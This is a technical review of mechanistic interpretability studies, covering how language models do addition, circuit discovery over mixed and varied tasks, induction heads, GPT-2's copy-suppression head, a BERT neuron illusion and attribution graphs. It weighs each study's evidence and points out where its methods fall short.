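Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, defend a more unified account. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers contain strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, together with a component that grows roughly in a straight line. They therefore describe each number a by nine quantities:

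a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, these quantities trace a helix, a curve that circles around a line while moving along it. When there are four periods, they give the number's position on four circles and one line.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum, replaced the first number's vector with another number's, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. At the most effective layer, the real vector raised it by 8.34 on average. A vector rebuilt from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, and one built from powers of a raised it by 3.09. A vector rebuilt from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, which can be found without a theory of how GPT-J represents numbers, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than those nine directions on three of five other tasks, including multiplication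 by 1.5, so it is not a full description of how GPT-J represents numbers.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In some layers, the nine quantities for the sum reproduced the effect of the vector at the last position better than the 27 directions of greatest variation. One percent of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with waves in a, b and a + b preserved about three quarters of that performance.

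They call this the clock algorithm, after the one in modular addition networks. They suspect that the blocks use trigonometric identities to turn two helices into one, but couldn't isolate the computation. They also accept that the clock may be one of several methods. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, although Llama3.1-8B got more of the sums right (98.0%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B).

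### One sum under three accounts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They used an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which others on one prompt, and found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer as roughly 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

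The heuristic account would describe the same sum with many more pieces. In an invented example, one neuron might favour answers from 80 to 99, another answers from 90 to 110, and a third answers that end in 5. Then 95 gets three boosts, while 85, 93 and 105 get two each.

On the helix account, the network adds angles:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Possible answers |
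|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The clock with period 100 narrows the answer to two numbers, and the faster clocks help to separate 95 from its neighbours, as they do in modular addition networks. None of the clocks can separate 95 from 195, because all four periods divide 100, so the straight-line component has to do that. A version of the helix without this component scored almost as well (6.83 instead of 7.21), but the test measured only how much the right answer's logit rose, so it would not have shown whether the logit for the answer 100 higher had risen just as much.

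### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies behind the heuristic and helix accounts both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't reconcile the two accounts. The studies differ more in their inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the clock on sums of numbers below 100, whereas Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and, in Llama 3, larger numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the others. A model could therefore use a clock for small sums and other methods for other arithmetic.

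Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies describe the mechanism at different levels. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 follows a pattern in a + b with period 10, and one that responds when the first number is even follows a pattern in a with period 2. The same neuron could be a heuristic in one study and one that reads from the helix in the other. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a larger mechanism. The pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit both descriptions, since the last digit is a position on the clock with period 10, and an estimate of size could come from the ruler or the slowest clock.

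The two studies disagree about how the network computes properties of the sum from properties of the two numbers. It could apply one rule, such as adding angles, to every pair. Or it could have learned many separate facts, such as that last digits 6 and 9 give 5, with no shared rule connecting them. Neither study settles which it does. Separately learned facts about the last digit and rough size of an answer would also leave periodic patterns in the network's activity, so finding a helix for the sum does not prove that the network added angles. And if it did add angles, the neurons that read the result could still look like a collection of heuristics.

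An experiment on the missing step could help show whether the models store separate facts or use a shared rule. Researchers could switch off the neurons in layers 14 to 18 that matter most for last digits 6 and 9, then test other pairs of digits. If accuracy fell only on sums with 6 and 9, that would support separate facts, whereas widespread damage would suggest a shared rule. The evidence supports the claim that these models represent numbers partly by periodic features and that individual neurons respond to coarse properties of a sum, but it doesn't yet show whether the models use a single algorithm.

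### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked what happens when researchers look for one circuit but the network uses two. The usual automated methods estimate how much each edge matters on each example, average these scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-scoring edges. These methods return one circuit whether or not the examples share a mechanism.

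The researchers made datasets in which half of the examples came from one task and half from another. One pair consisted of addition and entity binding, in which a model has to remember which thing goes with which place. For example, a prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ask for the contents of box D. They extracted circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of its edges each time, and tested them on new examples:

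| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. It seems to be mostly the other two put together. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

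Averaging edge scores across tasks can produce a circuit that combines separate mechanisms. Suppose one edge scores 8 on every addition example and 0 on every entity-binding example, while another scores 1 on all of them. In a balanced mixture, their averages are 4 and 1, so the specialised edge ranks higher. Edges that matter only for entity binding can be selected in the same way. Faithfulness then measures whether the selected edges are sufficient for the behaviour. The score will be high if each example has the edges it needs, whether addition and entity binding share one mechanism or use two separate ones.

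This outcome is common but not inevitable. With a cruder method of estimating edge importance, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2 small, the researchers combined prompts that require naming the right person with prompts that require completing a repeated sequence. When naming prompts made up 30% of the examples, the circuit reached 88% of the score of a dedicated naming circuit, and at 40% the scores were equal. A mechanism behind only 1% of examples would be easier to miss, because an edge that scores 8 on those examples and 0 on the rest averages 0.08, far below an edge that always scores 1.

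### Transfer between versions of one task

Mixing two tasks is artificial, so Rai and colleagues also looked for differences within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 7 for naming a person, 17 for entity binding, 5 for addition and 3 for completing a sequence. The variants differed in difficulty, sentence form or vocabulary. For example, an addition prompt might have three numbers instead of two, or be phrased as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" They extracted a circuit from 600 prompts of each variant and tested it on 200 prompts of other variants that differed from it in only one respect.

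For a circuit from variant i tested on variant j, they calculated

shortfall = f(circuit from j, tested on j) − f(circuit from i, tested on j)

where f is faithfulness. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the noise floors of both variants. To estimate a variant's noise floor, they drew two random samples from its test prompts, with repeats allowed, and measured the difference in its own circuit's faithfulness. They did this 2,000 times and took the value that 95% of the differences stayed below. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

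They excluded one pair because its noise floor was about 122 points. The other 136 pairs, from three models, gave these results:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a person | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, a circuit for one answer position can work on another even when the reverse fails. Each prompt listed eight things in eight boxes, with a question about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first thing scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth scored 0.93 on those same questions. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own questions, but its full results put that score at 0.80.) The circuit for the eighth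 thing scored 1.22 on questions about the first.

One explanation for such a result is that one mechanism includes the other. The eighth-position circuit scored at least 0.86 on all eight positions, so it may contain everything the model needs for the first position plus something extra. Alternatively, the two variants may use different mechanisms that share some parts, and one circuit happens to include enough of both. The mixture experiment shows why good scores on all eight positions can't rule out this second explanation.

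A third explanation is that the extraction method finds better circuits on some datasets than on others. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on naming prompts that mention the subject first scored 0.85 on a test set with both name orders, while the circuit found on both orders scored 0.73. A variant's own circuit is not always the best one, so poor transfer may reflect a poorly chosen circuit. The noise floor covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Even circuits from two halves of one variant's data shared only 58% of their combined edges. Between variants, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way and 45% for pairs that transferred neither way.

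The count also treats small and large failures alike. On addition, where the noise floors were very low, no circuit fell short by more than about 3 percentage points, but two pairs still counted as transferring only one way. The entity binding failure described above was 66 points.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, come from replacing names with letter labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, where the letter circuit scored 0.83, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, where the name circuit scored 0.73. The two-way failure is fairly convincing evidence because it recurs across models, but different edges could still carry out the same steps on letters and names.

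The evidence from some of the other four is weaker. One pair, tested in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, consists of questions about the third thing and questions about the eighth. On the third-position questions, the eighth-position circuit scored 0.96, which was counted as a failure because the third-position circuit scored 1.08. But a score of 1 means that a circuit matches the full network, so the eighth-position circuit was the closer match. The evidence for this pair comes almost entirely from the eighth-position questions, where the third-position circuit scored 0.39 and the eighth-position circuit scored 0.93.

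### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the examples before extracting any circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. For each example, estimate how much every edge contributes to the answer. This gives a list of about ten thousand scores for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
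2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
3. Compress each of these records to 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between examples.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to put similar examples together.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-discovery method on each cluster.
6. Test every circuit on new examples, and compare the results with circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

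The method separated whole tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it sorted a mixture of two tasks into seven clusters, three with only sequences to complete and four with only naming prompts. The resulting circuits mostly worked on only one task, whereas circuits from random groups worked on both. Within tasks, the method largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. Four of these pairs also gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, compared with two when the researchers divided the examples at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random division.

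The clusters are only hypotheses about which examples share a mechanism, because the algorithm groups examples by the edges they use, and different edges can carry out the same mechanism, as they did for copying. This seems to happen with addition too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clustering perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, and their circuits had only 36% of their combined edges in common. Yet each circuit scored as well as the other on both kinds of sum. This transfer test gives no reason to think there are two mechanisms, even though the clusters alone would suggest it.

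The number of clusters is also uncertain. On datasets with two or three variants of one task, the automatic rule produced a median of 10 clusters. For their tests within tasks, the researchers therefore set the number of clusters to the number of variants, without giving the algorithm the variant labels. In ordinary use, nobody would know the right number. A researcher would have to propose what the examples in a cluster have in common, write new examples with that property, and check whether the cluster's circuit explains them better than the other circuits do.

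### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures how similarly a model handles different parts of a task without first deciding which edges belong to a circuit. For each part, Sun ranks all the edges by how much ablating each one changes performance on average. The similarity of two parts is the correlation between their rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. A model is stable on a task if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, the average correlation between parts exceeds a chosen value.

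Sun applied this to addition in gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter model. Sun split the task into 64 parts, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits for the two numbers. At a threshold of 0.6, the parts formed about five families, depending mainly on whether the numbers had equal lengths, they had nearly equal lengths, the first was longer, or the second was longer. At 0.4, all 64 formed one family, and as the threshold approached 1, each became a separate family. So the measure doesn't determine how many mechanisms there are, although some divisions persist over a range of thresholds.

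The split between sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number matches the model's performance. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the correct sum stays the same. Sun concludes that the model's addition is not commutative, and the accuracy figures alone support that conclusion. The edge rankings suggest where to look for the cause, but they don't show that the different circuits cause the errors. The averages include sums that the model gets wrong, so poor performance could itself change the ranking.

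A change of circuit isn't always a fault, as an experiment with true-or-false expressions illustrates. In expressions that use only "not", adding brackets never changes the answer. But the ranking of phi-1.5's edges changed when there were brackets, and the model's accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so Sun expects a good model to process expressions with and without brackets differently. The rankings again differed, but accuracy stayed about the same.

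The stability measure ignores the possibility that different edges carry out the same algorithm. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms needs a longer description and should therefore generalise less reliably. That may justify using stability to predict performance, but low stability is still poor evidence that the algorithm has changed. Low stability is more useful for choosing which inputs to compare by intervention, such as sums with the longer number first and sums with the longer number second.

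### What a general account of a patchwork must predict

A unifying hypothesis can propose many mechanisms instead of a single algorithm. "The model adds by combining many heuristics" is one example, and it may be true of every sum. On its own, though, it predicts almost nothing, because it fits any answer the model might give. A more detailed version specifies which neurons respond to which patterns and which answers they make more likely, and Nikankin and colleagues used it to predict which neurons to remove to damage a particular sum. A further test would be to add up the 3,200 selected neurons' contributions to each possible answer and use the totals to predict which wrong number the model will give. If that worked, the account would be much shorter than a table of 500,000 additions, even though it includes many heuristics.

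An account that assigns different mechanisms to different inputs needs to say in advance which inputs use which mechanism. Otherwise it can fit any pattern of transfer, as with the claim that the model uses one mechanism for some questions about boxes and another for the rest. The claim that the mechanism changes with distance in the list is easier to refute, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct support it. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined edges, and this overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41% for the first and eighth positions. Because the decline is gradual, there may be no definite number of mechanisms.

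Finding a single mechanism is misleading when the method would have found one anyway. Averaging edge scores always returns one circuit, just as clustering with a fixed number of groups always returns that many groups. A helix that represents the sum is better evidence of a single mechanism, because it could have failed to reproduce the network's behaviour, but it leaves open whether a single rule produced the helix.

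Sorting examples also cannot separate mechanisms that work together on every example. Rai and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier work had identified a single circuit. Addition poses the same problem because each sum draws on many heuristics. These heuristics are also invisible in circuits that treat a whole MLP block as one node. This helps explain how addition circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could transfer between different wordings with almost no loss, even if the blocks compute sums using a mix of heuristics. The same blocks may compute all these sums, but that doesn't imply that the neurons inside them follow one rule.

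## Describing one attention head over all text

Researchers can also start from a single component instead of a task and ask what it does on any text. The behaviour to explain is then the component's effect on the model's next-token predictions, and the domain is all text, or at least all text like the model's training data. The component may do very little on most of that text.

### Induction heads

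An induction head helps a model continue repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, two heads in different layers work together:

1. At "Dursley", the earlier head records that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for positions that come just after an earlier "Mrs", and attends to "Dursley".
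3. The induction head raises the logit of "Dursley".

The rule doesn't depend on the words, so it also works on random tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence shown twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's logit. More than one mechanism can meet this definition. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of an alternative in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

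Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the loss, or prediction error, at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They gave six arguments, based on 34 transformers:

- **Timing.** In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. (A gap of 0.4 means giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models can't build the two-head circuit, and they developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.
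- **Changed architecture.** When the researchers let each head combine information about a token with information about the one before it, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.
- **Ablation.** In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared when they ablated the induction heads.
- **Examples.** In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that met the definition also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns.
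- **Weights.** In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the researchers could work out from the weights how an induction head operates, and they saw no other mechanism that could be producing the in-context learning.
- **Continuity.** Measurements of small and large models during training looked alike.

They graded each argument by the size and type of model. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning:

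| Argument | Small, no MLP blocks | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Examples | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Weights | Weak | None | None |
| Continuity | None | None | Analogy only |

For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something, they considered the ablations strong evidence in both types of small model.

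The evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, so two changes could appear simultaneous without being closely connected. They also suggest that the timing may reflect a broader change, in which models learn for the first time to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads may be only one of several mechanisms that this makes possible.

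### The signature of induction and its importance

Later ablations partly filled the gap for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating equal numbers of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for such sequences, but it doesn't show how much they contribute on ordinary text.

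Removing a single head gives less consistent results. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the top induction head clearly damaged copying in three small models but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head. Other heads may have compensated where the effect was small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports such compensation for induction heads and name movers.

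*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) divides what Olsson and colleagues had treated as one phenomenon, distinguishing heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or other units of meaning. With the token-level heads ablated, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The concept-level heads handle tasks such as translating words, so they may matter more for in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' examples showed that one head can both copy random tokens and help to translate, but a score based on random tokens could miss heads that mainly work with meaning.

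A high score on repeated random tokens is a signature of induction, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to separate the two by changing the training data. They trained some models on natural text only and others, with equal compute, on natural text plus snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At a billion parameters, clear induction heads appeared earlier in the model trained only on natural text.

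They then ablated the head with the highest induction score in each layer and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads. The table shows the relative change in performance on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, with ten examples of the task in each prompt.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With snippets: induction heads | With snippets: random heads |
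|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, ablating induction heads did more damage in the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism is different from making the model depend on it. The distinction is sound, but this experiment supports it less firmly than the induction-head results alone suggest. Removing random heads improved one model by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order, giving drops of 10.4 points with natural text and 14.1 with snippets. At a billion parameters, the model that showed the signature earlier also relied more on its induction heads. The clearest evidence for the distinction is therefore at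 the smallest size.

Separate evidence suggests that models can copy without the attention pattern that defines induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on that pattern. Some still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models, in a test on sequences of 128 tokens. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies.

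### A head that suppresses repetition

An induction head is defined by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, and the definition doesn't cover what the head does on other text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) aims to explain the main role of one head, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), across GPT-2 small's whole training distribution. L10H7 was already known as one of the heads that lower the correct name's logit in indirect object identification, which seemed odd in a well-trained model.

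The proposed explanation is that L10H7 keeps the model from repeating words indiscriminately. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a sentence about Mary and John, the head also lowers the logit of "Mary" when the name movers predict it, even though repeating "Mary" is correct there.

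The rule has two parts that can be checked in the weights. If the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. The head should also attend to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head the vector for one predicted token and compared its attention to every token in the vocabulary, it attended most to the matching token 95.7% of the time.

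These calculations cover the whole vocabulary but describe an idealised head that receives information about one token at a time. They also count each token once, however common it is. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "to", which make up a small part of the vocabulary but a large part of any text. On real text, tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

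The rule also accounts for results that researchers had treated separately. L10H7 scored highest of all the heads in GPT-2 small both at suppressing names and at suppressing the continuation of repeated random sequences, which is the opposite of what an induction head does. The rule also helps explain why ablating the name movers does so little damage. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", L10H7 and a similar head have less to suppress. This change accounts for 39% of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured in later components.

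### How much of the head the rule explains

To test the rule on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and considered only the head's direct contribution to the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. At each position in a text, the test works as follows:

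1. Decode the vector that enters the head, to find out which tokens the model currently predicts.
2. Rank the earlier tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them. Keep the head's contributions from the top 5% and replace the rest with averages.
3. For each contribution that remains, keep only the part that directly changes the logit of the token it came from, and only if it lowers that logit.
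4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the predictions with this restricted head.
5. Measure it again with the head's whole direct contribution replaced by an average.

They average both divergences over the text and calculate

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence without the head)

If removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 on average and restricting it changed them by 0.023, the rule would explain 77% of the effect. The actual result was 76.9%. Applying only step 2 gave 95.2% and applying only step 3 gave 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes rather than where it reads.

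McDougall and colleagues also divided the positions into 100 groups by how much removing the head changed the predictions. In the group with the largest changes, the rule explained 88.1%, so the overall score doesn't come only from many positions where the head hardly matters.

### The other 23 per cent

The 76.9% is a ratio of averages, so it doesn't mean the head follows the rule on 76.9% of inputs. The remainder could come from a small discrepancy on all inputs or from a different function on a few kinds of text.

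Part of it comes from the rule being too narrow. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In these cases, the most suppressed token was usually a related one, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses the attended word and its variants. This broader rule is still simple, and it makes new predictions about which logits should fall.

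Other results suggest larger gaps between the rule and the head's behaviour. The restricted head reproduced 82% of the original head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases could not cancel out. Cancelling matters because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them. The rule did better where the head changed the loss most, so McDougall and colleagues attribute the 45% figure mainly to the many positions where the head is not very useful.

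A score of 76.9% is also less impressive compared with other heads than with zero. The researchers applied the same ablations to the other heads in the last three layers, and many scored over 50%, though none as high as L10H7. Some of L10H7's score must therefore come from features that many late heads share.

The test also keeps the head's actual attention to the tokens that the rule selects. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model predicted each earlier token. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect, even though they left its output unrestricted. Allowing for related words and fitting two numbers for each vocabulary token raised this to 61%. The rule describes what the head responds to much better than how strongly it responds.

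McDougall and colleagues looked for a second function in the worst failures of the adjusted version. Of 6,000 cases, 57 had a large divergence, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. They think the approximation missed copy suppression there, not that the head was doing another job. This is plausible, but 57 cases are too few to rule out an unusual function on a rare kind of text.

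The evidence supports the claim that most of L10H7's average direct effect on text like GPT-2's training data comes from suppressing words the model is about to repeat, but it doesn't show that the head does nothing else on any input. To defend that broader claim, researchers would need to show that the rest of the head's effect is small on each kind of text, or state in advance where the rule fails and why. The exceptions for function words are a start, because anyone can check them on new sentences.

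### A neuron with three meanings

Researchers often guess what a unit does by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this method can give a different answer for each dataset. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and called each number a neuron.

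Among sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and cases. The model was the same each time, and any one of these datasets alone would have suggested a clear but misleading description of the neuron.

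The same was true of other neurons. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets chosen with a random direction, meaning an arbitrary weighted combination of all 768 neurons. So a clear pattern in the top examples doesn't show that the neuron has a special role.

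The top ten examples are a biased sample of what a neuron responds to. They make up about 0.006% of the 164,246 Quora sentences, and they all come from one extreme of the neuron's range. BERT also places similar sentences close together. If one question about a song lies far out in some direction, other questions about songs probably lie there too, even if sentences don't generally become more about music in that direction. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the topic at the edge can differ between datasets.

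A few unusual sentences appear in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the farthest 10%, so it doesn't depend on these outliers alone.

To examine the whole range of activation, they then sorted the sentences for each neuron and dataset into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If a neuron tracks something related to the word, the frequency should rise or fall steadily across all five groups. Five different frequencies would do this by chance in 2 of their 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time.

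Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word showed a steady trend, but only 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four datasets. Most of the trends therefore depended on the dataset. If the datasets were unrelated, we would expect such agreement in only about 0.06% of combinations, given the rates in each. Some neurons therefore seem to track something across all four kinds of text, but the words that most often showed steady trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", not words about songs or battles.

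Sampling the whole range weakens the conclusion from "neuron 221 detects questions about songs" to "some neurons vary with widespread features of language". Even this is a correlation, because the researchers did not change a neuron and measure the effect. The same bias affects one result for L10H7. McDougall and colleagues found that 80% of sampled cases fitted copy suppression, but they drew the sample from the 5% of positions where the head improved predictions most. The 76.9% figure is better evidence for a general claim because it covers all the sampled text.

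### Mechanistic unit tests

Interventions can also mislead, because an ablation may change the target behaviour either by removing the proposed mechanism or by damaging something much broader. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 paper, proposes four checks called mechanistic unit tests, named after the small tests programmers write for parts of a program. They could be applied to L10H7 as follows.

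To test whether the finding survives rewording, the researcher rewrites the sentence around "love" in several ways, making sure that earlier layers still predict a repeat of the word. L10H7 should suppress that prediction each time. If the effect disappears, the original result may have depended on the template or on a familiar phrase.

To test the rule on matched negatives, the researcher writes similar sentences that contain "love" but in which the model doesn't predict it again. If the rule is right, the head should barely change the logit for "love" in these sentences. If the head still lowers the logit just as much, it may be suppressing any word that appeared earlier, or responding to "love" itself. Rewording the original sentence can't reveal this, because every reworded version still meets the rule's condition.

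Removing copy suppression should have little effect where the model isn't about to repeat a word. If it makes predictions worse everywhere, the intervention is too broad to support a claim about repetition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows why this check is needed. It found that circuits made of whole components recurred across examples of a task, and that ablating them did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size. But these circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks for different tasks, so they revealed little about any particular task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied too much between examples to describe it in general.

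An intervention should work better than a simple baseline of the same size, such as ablating the same number of random heads. Otherwise, almost any change of that size might produce the effect. The study of BERT compared neurons with random directions, and the neurons did no better. Other heads' scores above 50% are a similar reason for caution about the L10H7 result.

Because these results depend on the intervention's strength, the paper recommends plotting the effect on the target against the damage elsewhere at several strengths, which gives a "specificity frontier". In an invented example, one ablation reduces unwanted repetition by 40% and damages other predictions by 20%, while another achieves the same reduction with 2% damage. Comparing only their effects on repetition would not show that the second is more specific.

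In a small pilot with distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, evidence from the target behaviour alone hid failures involving particular words and negation.

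## Tracing single prompts in a production model

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Researchers don't have to pick a task or average over a dataset, so they can apply the method to almost any sentence. But each graph covers a single input, and researchers often draw conclusions from it about the model in general.

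### How a graph is built

Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, which are usually inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or discussions of basketball. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting how many features are active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

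A model that uses these features in place of its MLP blocks is called a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they want to study:

1. Run the original model and record where each attention head attends. Keep these attention patterns fixed.
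2. Measure the difference between each MLP block's real output and the features' reconstruction. Add it back as an "error node", a fixed quantity that can't be interpreted.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. By default, this removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained.
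5. Group features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes", such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

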